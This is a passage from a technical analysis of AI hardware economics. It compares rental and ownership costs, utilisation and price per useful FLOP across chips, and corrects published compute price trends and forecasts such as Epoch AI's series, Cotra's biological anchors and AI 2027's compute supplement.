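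Total cost of ownership (TCO) is the right numerator for a company that buys chips and uses them for most of their lives. A company that rents chips should use the rent it pays. An owner who could rent the chips out should also consider the market rental rate when deciding whether a project is worthwhile, since using the chips means giving up that income.

Rental prices for the same chip vary widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the median advertised price in mid-October was $3.53 an hour, 29% above the index of actual transactions. SemiAnalysis explains that most rentals are privately negotiated contracts of at least six months, while providers change their advertised prices only occasionally. An estimate should therefore use a contract price for a large training run and an advertised price for a few hours of testing.

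The price per FLOP also depends on when the contract was signed. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and to about $2.65 in May, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. The chip delivered the same number of FLOP per hour throughout, so a customer who signed in May paid about 56% more per FLOP than one who signed the previous October.

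The October 2026 rent is 1.9 times the ownership cost of $1.45. Cottier and colleagues found a similar gap for older models, with costs based on cloud prices about twice those based on owning the hardware. However, their ownership estimates left out the building and financing, and including them would have narrowed the gap.

Using rent instead of ownership cost can change which chip is cheaper. SemiAnalysis's ownership cost for NVIDIA's B200, implied by the inference results described earlier, is about $1.73 an hour. At 30% utilisation, 10^18 useful FLOP in BF16 would cost an owner $0.71 on a B200, compared with $1.17 on an H100 at 35%. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200's rent at $9.52 an hour in late November. The same work costs $3.92 on a B200 rented at that price, compared with $2.20 on a rented H100.

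The B200 figure is an implied price from one week in a very tight market, so it may be well above what large customers pay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt Blackwell site earns nearly $200 million a month. SemiAnalysis estimates that this much power supports about 48,000 GPUs, so each would earn at most $5.70 an hour. At that rate, computation on a B200 would cost $2.35, still slightly more than on the H100. SemiAnalysis notes that H100s can offer the best value for training, which has kept demand for them high.

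### Counting idle time once

Idle time can enter the calculation through the hourly cost or through utilisation, but not both. Suppose an H100 costs its owner $1.45 for every hour of the year, is in use 70% of the time, and reaches 35% utilisation while in use. There are two correct ways to calculate the price of 10^18 useful FLOP:

- **Through utilisation.** Over all hours, the chip reaches 0.70 × 35% = 24.5% of its peak. Dividing $1.45 by 24.5% of the peak output gives $1.66.
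- **Through cost.** Each hour of use costs $1.45 ÷ 0.70 = $2.07. Dividing this by 35% of the peak output also gives $1.66.

Combining the $2.07 with the 24.5% would give $2.38, which is 43% too high. This mistake is easy to make with a cost figure from someone else's model, because "hourly cost" may refer to every hour or only to the hours sold. A customer's rent already covers the provider's idle time.

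Epoch AI calls the 71% in its model a utilisation rate, so it is easy to mistake for the share of peak FLOPS that a chip achieves. The figure describes power draw and applies only to the electricity cost. A chip can draw most of its maximum power while doing useful work at a third of its peak FLOPS.

Chips can also lose time before they start work. If chips with a four-year life wait six months for a data centre to get power, the equipment cost per hour of service rises by 14%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, which limits this loss today, but they warn that fixed delivery schedules could leave more chips in warehouses. They estimate that a one-year delay reduces the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt US data centre by about $550 million, more than if electricity prices doubled.

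### The MI300X's break-even price

The price at which one chip matches another depends on their relative useful speed:

break-even hourly cost = other chip's hourly cost × useful speed ÷ other chip's useful speed

AMD's MI300X has 1.32 times the H100's 16-bit peak, but in the 2024 matrix-multiplication benchmark it ran at 0.86 times the H100's speed. The table shows what each ratio implies for a company that can own an H100 for $1.45 an hour or rent one for $2.74.

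| Basis for comparison | MI300X speed ÷ H100 speed | Break-even ownership cost | Break-even rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak | 1.32 | $1.92 | $3.62 |
| BF16 benchmark, 2024 | 0.86 | $1.25 | $2.36 |
| FP8 benchmark, 2024 | 0.77 | $1.12 | $2.12 |
| Training on two servers, 2024 | 0.80–0.91 | $1.16–1.32 | $2.19–2.49 |
| BF16 at 58% of the MI300X's peak | 1.05 | $1.53 | $2.89 |

The last row assumes that the MI300X can now sustain the same share of its peak as the related MI300A. If so, better software has raised its break-even price by more than a fifth since 2024, though that price is still well below the one implied by the peak.

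Both sides of the comparison should use the full system cost. Patel and colleagues, who ran the benchmark, compared clusters of about 16,000 chips and found that nearly 40% of the MI300X's cost advantage over the H200 came from cheaper networking. A comparison of chip prices would miss that saving. They still concluded that, with AMD's public software, the MI300X delivered less training per dollar than NVIDIA's chips, although custom development software changed the result.

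### Ironwood against GB300

In SemiAnalysis's *TPUv7* (November 2025), Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would pay $1.60 an hour to rent one of Google's Ironwood TPUs, about 41% less than the hourly cost of owning a GB300. Assuming an MFU of 40% on Ironwood and 30% on the GB300, they concluded that each effective FLOP would cost about 52% less on Ironwood.

The result can be reconstructed from the two chips' dense BF16 peaks, 2,310 TFLOP/s for Ironwood and 2,500 for the GB300, a ratio of 0.92:

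relative cost = (0.59 ÷ 0.92) × (30% ÷ 40%) = 0.64 × 0.75 = 0.48

The first factor, which covers hourly cost and peak speed, makes Ironwood 36% cheaper if both chips reach the same MFU. The second factor, the assumed difference in MFU, raises that advantage to 52%. Ironwood breaks even at an MFU of 0.64 × 30%, or about 19%.

| Ironwood MFU | GB300 MFU | Cost per effective FLOP on Ironwood |
|---|---|---|
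| 40% | 30% | 52% lower |
| 30% | 30% | 36% lower |
| 40% | 45% | 28% lower |
| 25% | 30% | 23% lower |
| 19% | 30% | about equal |

The MFU values are assumed rather than measured by running the same job on both chips. Patel and colleagues argue that Google has had less reason to inflate its peak figures, because it designed TPUs mainly for its own use, and that Anthropic employs former Google compiler engineers who can tune the software. Both points are plausible, and PaLM reached 46% on an older TPU, so high utilisation is possible. A customer without similar compiler expertise may not reach 40%.

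The hourly costs are also estimates. They come from a commercial model that SemiAnalysis sells, and the price to Anthropic is what Patel and colleagues believe it pays, at the low end of the range they had heard for outside customers. If Ironwood cost 20% more than they assumed, its advantage would fall from 52% to 43% with their MFU values and from 36% to 23% with equal MFUs. For Google, which doesn't pay its own margin, they put the possible saving at 62% and the break-even MFU at 15%.

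The same method can show when a newer NVIDIA chip is worth its higher cost. Patel and Nishball estimated that a GB200 costs 1.6 times as much per hour as an H100, and its BF16 peak is 2.5 times as high. If an H100 reaches 35% MFU, the GB200 matches its cost per realised FLOP at about 22% MFU. Most well-tuned runs should exceed that, but Reflection AI's Beam, which reached 21% on related chips, would have fallen just short.

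### Low, central and high cases

A single price per FLOP doesn't show how uncertain its inputs are. A simple remedy is to choose a low, central and high value for each input, then vary one input at a time while keeping the others at their central values. The table does this for a company that owns H100s and runs a mixture of jobs. In the central case, each chip costs $1.45 an hour and does useful work at an average of 15% of its peak over all paid hours, so 10^18 useful FLOP cost $2.72.

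| Input | Low-cost value | Central value | High-cost value | Resulting price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation over all paid hours | 25% | 15% | 10% | $1.63–4.08 |
| Server, network and storage per GPU | $25,000 | $31,250 | $52,400 | $2.31–4.11 |
| Service life | 6 years | 4 years | 3 years | $2.15–3.30 |
| Electricity price per kWh | 4.2 cents | 8.3 cents | 16.7 cents | $2.64–2.88 |
| Building cost per kilowatt | $10,000 | $14,000 | $18,000 | $2.58–2.86 |

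Utilisation matters most, with a 2.5-fold difference between its low and high cases. Equipment cost comes second, at 1.8-fold, but a buyer with a firm quote can remove most of that uncertainty. Service life is harder to predict. Until late 2025, most of the industry expected H100 rents to fall a lot as Blackwell chips arrived, yet SemiAnalysis reports that some customers have renewed H100 contracts at the rates they agreed to two or three years earlier. Epoch AI's data-centre model is even more sensitive to lifespan, with annual costs of about $13 billion if IT equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

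Setting every input to its most favourable value gives $0.98, and setting every input to its least favourable gives $8.08. That range is too wide to be useful, because all five inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. If the errors are independent, a better range comes from combining their proportional effects:

combined factor = exp(√(a² + b² + c² + …))

Here a, b, c and so on are the natural logarithms of each input's high-case price divided by the central price. For example, utilisation contributes ln(4.08 ÷ 2.72) = 0.41. The combined factor is about 1.85, which gives a high case of $5.03. Repeating the calculation with the low-case prices gives $1.51.

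The range of $1.50 to $5 is based on the assumption that server price and utilisation are independent. But a large, experienced company may get both cheaper servers and higher utilisation, while a small one gets neither, so a range meant to cover all owners should be somewhat wider. The range for a particular owner can be narrower.

A customer who rents H100s for one large training run has fewer unknowns. The rent might be between $2.65 and $3.53 per GPU-hour, a 1.3-fold range, and MFU between 30% and 45%, a 1.5-fold range. If failures waste between 5% and 25% of the time, that adds another 1.3-fold range. Utilisation is again the largest source of uncertainty, but the customer can reduce that uncertainty cheaply with a short test. Renting eight H100s for eight hours at $3.53 per GPU-hour costs $226, although a test that small can't measure the communication losses of a large cluster.

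## Correcting published price trends and forecasts

To check a published price of computation, a reader needs to know which peak and which price the analyst used, whether the analyst applied a utilisation rate, and whether an earlier source had already applied one. Well-known price series and forecasts differ on all four points.

### AI Impacts in 2017

*Current FLOPS prices*, by the research group AI Impacts, put the price of one GFLOPS (10^9 FLOP/s) at between $0.03 and $3 in November 2017. The lower figure is the recommended retail price of the cheapest graphics card divided by its peak FP32 rate as listed on Wikipedia, and it excludes the cost of electricity and the rest of the computer. AI Impacts judged such peaks to be "between somewhat optimistic and ten times too high", so it corrected the GPU price to between $0.03 and $0.30.

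The upper figure comes from AI Impacts' *Price-performance trend in top supercomputers* (2017), which divided the reported prices of nine leading machines by the LINPACK speeds their operators had measured. The cheapest, China's Sunway TaihuLight, cost $2.94 per GFLOPS, about a hundred times the peak-based GPU price. AI Impacts could not explain so large a gap, since peak performance usually exceeds actual performance by a factor closer to two.

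The number format probably explains much of it. LINPACK uses 64-bit arithmetic, and in that format AI Impacts' own GPU prices were $0.30 to $0.80 per peak GFLOPS, at least ten times the FP32 minimum. Allowing another factor of two for the difference between peak and measured speed leaves a gap of roughly two to five times. The supercomputer's price also covers a network, memory and storage, while the GPU's price covers only a card. These differences could plausibly account for the rest, although nobody has itemised them.

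A unit error makes the page's hourly prices ten times too low. AI Impacts spread a cost of $0.03 to $3 per GFLOPS over three years and gave a range of $1.1 × 10^-7 to $1.1 × 10^-5 per GFLOPS-hour. Three years contain 26,280 hours, so the range should be $1.1 × 10^-6 to $1.1 × 10^-4. That equals $0.32 to $32 per 10^18 FLOP, the unit used for the H100 earlier.

### Trends by number format, 2019 to 2023

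AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) again used peak figures, but took prices from online shops and treated each number format separately. The price of a FLOP/s was falling tenfold every 17 years in FP32, every 10 years in FP16, and every 5 years in FP16 with fused multiply-adds, the operation that Tensor Cores perform. AI Impacts suggested that FP16 might be "catching up" as designers gave it more space on the chip, in which case the faster rates would not last.

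The five-year figure is also the most sensitive to a change in utilisation, because it combines the ordinary FP16 rates of older cards with the Tensor Core rates of newer ones. AI Impacts cites an engineer who knew of nobody coming close to the early Tensor Cores' 120 TFLOP/s peak on real tasks. If utilisation dropped when Tensor Cores arrived, the realised price fell more slowly than the peak price.

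In 2022, Epoch AI merged two datasets into one of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 GPUs known to have trained notable AI models, it doubled every 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspected that the faster rate reflected laboratories buying better GPUs over time. Epoch AI found no significant difference between the FP16 and FP32 trends, and attributed AI Impacts' much faster Tensor Core trend to a sample of nine data points.

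Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) narrowed the sample to 47 AI chips and found that FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. It reports that training uses only 20–70% of the peak. It also gives prices in FLOP per dollar, which requires assuming a service life. The best chip, an AMD gaming card, reached 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, assuming it runs continuously at its peak for two years. For chips available only to rent, Epoch AI estimated a price from the cloud price, assuming a 40% profit margin.

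| Series | Period | Performance figure | Growth in peak performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2011–2020 | FP32, cheapest cards | 15% a year |
| AI Impacts | 2015–2020 | FP16, cheapest cards | 26% |
| AI Impacts | 2015–2020 | FP16 including Tensor Cores, cheapest cards | 58% |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | FP32, all GPUs | 33% |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | FP32, best GPU of each month | 26% |
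| Epoch AI | 2010–2023 | FP32, AI chips | 39% |

None of these series includes a utilisation rate, so utilisation cannot explain why they differ. Their annual growth rates range from 15% to 58% only because they use different chips, prices and number formats.

### Epoch AI's 2026 series

The most recent series weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more peak performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance is measured as Total Processing Performance (TPP), the bit-weighted peak described earlier, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, the estimate is 45% a year.

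Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. The 49% figure averages slow growth with the jump from a single change of chip generation, so it is an unreliable basis for extrapolation.

Epoch AI publishes the spending and relative performance per dollar behind each quarter's average, so a reader can repeat the calculation. Fitting an exponential trend to the 12 quarters gives 49% again. Changing the inputs shows which choices matter:

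| Chips included | GB300 rated by | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All | TPP | 49% |
| All | 16-bit peak | 40% |
| NVIDIA chips listed separately | TPP | 48% |
| NVIDIA chips listed separately | 16-bit peak | 36% |

The GB300 makes a large difference because its unusually fast four-bit mode raises its TPP to about 1.5 times what its 16-bit peak would give, and because it accounted for more than half of all spending by late 2025. Buyers who train in BF16 don't benefit from that mode, so 40% is the better growth rate for them.

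Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their suppliers, which makes the chips look cheap. Leaving them out hardly changes the growth rate of performance per dollar, but it lowers the average for the last quarter of 2025 by about 8%.

The series covers chips that buyers have purchased, not those already running. It uses a single price for each chip except the H100, and no price includes the server. Omitting the server and other costs matters when they grow at a different rate from the chip price. Using Epoch AI's chip prices, with the H100 at its 2025 price, a GB200 offers 1.76 times the H100's peak performance per dollar. Using SemiAnalysis's total hourly costs, given earlier, the ratio is 1.56.

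### Level and slope

Since realised performance per dollar is the peak figure times utilisation, the two growth rates are related by

realised growth factor = peak growth factor × (final utilisation ÷ initial utilisation)^(1 ÷ years)

If utilisation is constant, the last term equals 1. At a constant utilisation of 35%, for example, every point in Epoch AI's series drops to 35% of its published value, but performance per dollar still grows by 49% a year and doubles every 1.7 years.

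If utilisation changes, the line tilts. Suppose it fell from 40% to 30% over the 2.75 years between the first and last quarters of the series:

1.49 × (30 ÷ 40)^(1 ÷ 2.75) = 1.34

Realised performance per dollar would then have grown by 34% a year instead of 49%. With a rise from 30% to 40%, it would have grown by 65% a year. The fall would put growth slightly below the lower end of Epoch AI's confidence interval, which covers only how much the quarterly averages vary around the trend.

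Short series are much more sensitive to such a change. The same fall from 40% to 30% over the 15 years of Epoch AI's 2022 dataset would lower its growth rate from 33% to 30%.

### Has utilisation fallen?

The hardware itself gives good reason to expect a fall. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, in the fastest NVIDIA data-centre GPU of each year, FP16 performance per unit of memory bandwidth grew by 30.2% a year from 2007 to 2025. Over 18 years that is more than a hundredfold increase, so a chip has to do far more arithmetic for each byte it transfers to or from memory to stay fully used.

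Utilisation did not fall a hundredfold, because larger matrices, better software and on-chip memory offset most of the imbalance. The imbalance also barely changed over the years Epoch AI's 2026 series covers. An H100 needs 295 FLOP per byte to reach its BF16 peak, and a GB200 needs about 310.

Reported training runs show no clear decline in utilisation before Blackwell. PaLM's 46% in 2022 was higher than Llama 3's 38–43% in 2024, but the two were trained on different vendors' chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) gives 35–50% as typical of well-optimised work and 10–20% for less optimised work, and notes that CoreWeave reports more than 50% on NVIDIA's Hopper chips.

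Cottier and colleagues cite 48% MFU for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model from 2022, but a stricter calculation gives 30%. Training took 1.16 million A100-hours, in which the chips could have performed 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP at their peak. Processing the roughly 366 billion training tokens required about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP for the weights. The 48% probably includes recomputed operations and excludes lost time, so comparing it with a stricter modern figure would show a decline in utilisation that did not happen.

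Blackwell is the generation most likely to show a real fall in utilisation, but the evidence is mixed, ranging from Beam's steady 21% to more than 50% in Lambda's tuned tests. If utilisation dips after each launch until the software catches up, a series based on new purchases would include many chips while their utilisation is still low.

The central utilisation estimates recommended earlier were 35% for large, well-tuned runs on Hopper and 30% on Blackwell. If those values describe the start and end of Epoch AI's series, correcting for utilisation lowers growth in BF16 performance per dollar from 40% to about 33% a year. Across the Blackwell range of 20–45%, the corrected growth rate could be anywhere from 14% to 54%. The correction seems more likely to lower growth modestly than to raise it, but nobody has published the data needed to confirm this, such as the average utilisation of the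 same large fleet over several years.

### When a price series makes computation look too expensive

Peak figures usually make computation look too cheap, but a series based on FP32, like the one by Baily and co-authors mentioned earlier, can make it look too expensive. Epoch AI found that FP16 on matrix units was about eight times as fast as FP32 on the average AI chip, and acknowledges that its FP32 prices are biased against such chips.

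At $26,000, an H100 costs $0.026 per GFLOPS at its BF16 peak and $0.075 at 35% utilisation. In FP32, it costs $0.39 per GFLOPS, which is 13 times AI Impacts' lowest price from 2017. Taken literally, that comparison would mean computation had become much more expensive.

Using the wrong FLOPS figure also distorts the estimated growth in performance per dollar. NVIDIA's K80 from 2014 offered 8 TFLOP/s in FP32 for $5,000, according to Cottier and colleagues. The H100 followed almost eight years later and cost about $30,000 in 2023. Performance per dollar in FP32 grew by only 4% a year between the two. A developer who moved from FP32 on the K80 to BF16 on the H100 gained 47% a year. Even if utilisation had dropped from 60% to 35%, the gain would have been 37% a year.

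Del Sozzo and colleagues measure performance in each format using the fastest available unit, whether general-purpose or matrix. For the top GPU of each year, FP16 performance grew by 68.7% a year and launch prices by 22.7%, so performance per dollar rose by about 37% a year. They report overall FP16 growth rates 26 to 37 percentage points above those of earlier studies that treated matrix units separately. Their FP16 growth rate includes the one-off gains from introducing FP16 and matrix units, so it is less reliable as a forecast than as a description of past growth.

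A chart's description can also change when its data does not. On 22 October 2025, in the notes to *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), Our World in Data described the performance figures as measurements from AI-specific benchmark tests. By the next day, it described them as theoretical peaks in FP32. Both versions list Epoch AI's hardware dataset as the source and give the same date for the last update.

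Readers of the earlier description would have thought the figures already reflected real performance. According to the new text, real performance may be higher than the chart shows, because training uses faster formats. That is correct for an H100, which at 35% of its BF16 peak delivers about 346 TFLOP/s, five times its FP32 peak. Multiplying the chart's value by 35% would make an H100's computation look about 15 times as expensive as it is.

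### Cotra's biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" forecasts when developers could afford to train a transformative AI model. It estimates how much computation the training would take by using comparisons with the human brain. The price of computation is one of the report's main inputs, and Epoch AI quotes Cotra's assumption that "effective" FLOP/s per dollar would double about every 2.5 years around 2025.

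Cotra's starting price is for "effective" computation, meaning computation that a developer can use, so it should already include the discount for utilisation. Applying 35% to it as well would count the loss twice. The doubling time needs no correction as long as utilisation stays constant.

Epoch AI called its 2.46-year doubling time "very well in line" with Cotra's assumption, but it had measured past peak performance, while Cotra was projecting effective performance. Cotra estimated that effective performance per dollar doubled every three to four years from 2008 to 2018. If both historical rates were right, utilisation would have fallen by 40% to 66% in ten years. The gap more likely comes from different samples of chips, because AI Impacts' FP32 trend, also based on peak performance, was slower still, with a doubling time of more than four years.

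### Recomputing the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), measures capacity in H100-equivalents. It assumes 40% utilisation in a chart of the leading company's total computation, 30% in the table of annual computing budgets, and 10% in an estimate of serving models to customers.

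The table of training runs does not state a rate, but its inputs reveal one. The model Agent-1 trains for eight months, from July 2025 to February 2026. During that time the world has 18 million H100-equivalents, of which the leading company uses 9%, and it devotes 40% of its share to training:

1. 18 million × 9% × 40% = 648,000 H100-equivalents.
2. At Dean's rounded 10^15 FLOP/s each, they would perform 1.36 × 10^28 FLOP in eight months at their peak.
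3. Dean lists 4 × 10^27 FLOP for the run, which is about 30% of that.

| Utilisation | Source of the rate | Agent-1 training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Peak | 1.4 × 10^28 |
| 40% | Dean, chart of total computation | 5.4 × 10^27 |
| 30% | Implied by Dean's training-run table | 4.1 × 10^27 |
| 13.9% | Beam's whole pretraining period, including lost time | 1.9 × 10^27 |

A rate of 30% is reasonable for a well-tuned run, but Dean applies it to every hour of the eight months. With Beam's losses, the run would perform less than half as much computation. Dean expects the leading company's computation to grow 3.4-fold a year, so correcting an error of that size would delay each milestone by about seven and a half months but leave the growth rate unchanged.

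Dean estimates that $5.4 billion bought 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2024, the forecast's first year, or about $2.20 for 10^18 FLOP. That matches the price calculated earlier for a rented H100 at 35% utilisation. However, the budget applies 30% utilisation to all of the company's work, although a third of its chips were serving customers, for which Dean's own rate is 10%. Using 10% for those chips lowers the average to 23% and raises the price to about $2.90.

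The forecast's later years depend on rapid price declines. For 2026, it has $30 billion buying an average of 4 million H100-equivalents, or $0.86 per hour for each. An owner pays a similar amount, $0.73 per H100-equivalent, because a GB200 costs $1.84 an hour and provides about 2.5 times an H100's BF16 peak. But customers paid $2.74 an hour to rent an H100 in October 2026. Dean's stated assumption also implies a higher price than the forecast's. If performance per dollar improved 1.4-fold a year from the 2024 level, the same capacity would cost about $44 billion.

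Mixing number formats can also distort a forecast. Dean defines H100-equivalents by TPP, then converts each into 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16. This works for the H100 but overstates the GB300, which counts as about 3.8 H100-equivalents but has only 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit peak. Dean also expected NVIDIA's Rubin to reach 6 PFLOP/s in FP16, but NVIDIA now lists 4 in BF16. Rubin's four-bit speed still gives it a TPP of nearly nine H100s, so a forecast in H100-equivalents could look accurate while overstating 16-bit training capacity.

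### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Some forecasts give only enough information to check part of the conversion. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that manufacturers could supply 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. At the H100's BF16 peak, those chips would need 105 days. At 40% utilisation, the run would take almost nine months, and at 30% almost a year. In FP8, which has twice the peak, the run would take half as long at the same utilisation.

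The number of chips and total FLOP determine only the product of utilisation, duration and peak throughput. Anyone who lowers the utilisation rate in such a forecast has to decide whether the run gets longer or the model receives less computation. Epoch AI's range runs from 20 million chips and 10^29 FLOP to 400 million chips and 5 × 10^30 FLOP. At the BF16 peak, these runs would take 58 and 146 days, so the two ends of the range differ in more than the number of chips.

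Shafiq and Biewer object to this whole approach, arguing that peak FLOP/s measures a ceiling that most systems don't come close to, and that new chip designs make it less comparable. Groq's inference chip, for example, keeps its data in on-chip memory and can move 150 terabytes a second, but the usual measure, external memory bandwidth, would be zero. They propose a separate forecast for each type of chip, based on what currently limits it.

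Shafiq and Biewer's argument is strongest for inference, where peak FLOP/s is already a poor guide. For training forecasts over the next few years, correcting the peak is probably good enough. They themselves expect GPU-based designs to remain dominant until 2028, and say that extrapolating from these designs may not cause large errors before then. Epoch AI defends peak performance more narrowly, as an upper bound and a common basis for comparing chips.

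### Costs based on chip-hours

Cottier and colleagues avoid most of these problems by estimating training costs from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Their method with cloud prices is simply

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

A cost calculated from chip-hours needs no adjustment for utilisation, because inefficient training takes more chip-hours and so already raises the cost. Dividing the result by utilisation would count the loss twice. At 35% utilisation, this would raise the estimate for GPT-4 from about $40 million to $114 million.

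Their preferred method replaces the rental price with the value that the hardware loses during training, plus energy:

hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 0.32 is the share of its value that a chip loses in a year. It comes from the FP32 price trend, so this method also depends indirectly on a peak-based series. But when Cottier and colleagues tested a faster decline, equivalent to performance per dollar growing by about 51% a year, their cost estimates rose by only 10% on average.

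When a developer has not published the chip-hours, Cottier and colleagues can estimate them by dividing the training FLOP by the FLOP/s achieved, which requires a utilisation rate. If they assumed 40% and the true rate was 20%, the estimated cost would be half the true cost. They consider chip-hours accurate only to within a factor of three, and the price of a GPU to within a factor of two. An auditor should therefore check, for each model, whether the chip-hours came from the developer or from this calculation.

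The BLOOM training run can be used to test cost estimates because its developers published the chip-hours. Cottier and colleagues estimated its cost at $2.0 million from cloud prices and $0.8 million from hardware and energy, so the choice of price changed the result 2.5-fold even with known chip-hours. They put the actual cost at about $1.2 million, based on the project's grant and the final run's share of the project's energy use. At that cost, BLOOM's computation came to about $3.10 per 10^18 useful FLOP.

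### Anthropic's statement on training compute

Estimating a model's training computation by running the price formula backwards can produce the same errors. On 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the further detail that many of them used "considerably less" and reports Anthropic's clarification that the totals include post-training.

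IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises comments by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. He credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress and believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, analysts who inferred training computation from a model's abilities would have overestimated it, whatever utilisation rate they used. Assuming too high a utilisation rate would also produce an overestimate, but he doesn't identify that as the cause of any overestimates.

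Large overestimates are more likely to come from wrong assumptions about how many chips a run used, or for how long, than from utilisation alone. If an analyst assumed 40% utilisation and this alone made the estimate ten times too high, the true rate would have been 4%, far below the range for large training runs. A twofold error would imply a true rate of 20%, which is entirely possible.

Inferring the size of one training run from a company's total computing capacity is especially risky, because the run may use only a small share of it. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic trained its Mythos model with around 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's overall supply of computation. Anthropic's statement does not rule this out, because it covers most of the company's models, not all. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing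 by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At $2.20 for 10^18 useful FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $220 million, only about 2% of that quarter's spending.

Regulators who use training computation as a threshold must make the same conversion. According to IT之家, Anthropic had supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point in California's SB 53 and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. On H100s running at their BF16 peak, 28 million chip-hours would reach 10^26 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, reaching it would take 80 million chip-hours, and a run of 28 million would perform only 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who multiplied chip-hours by peak FLOP/s would wrongly conclude that the 28-million-hour run had reached 10^26.
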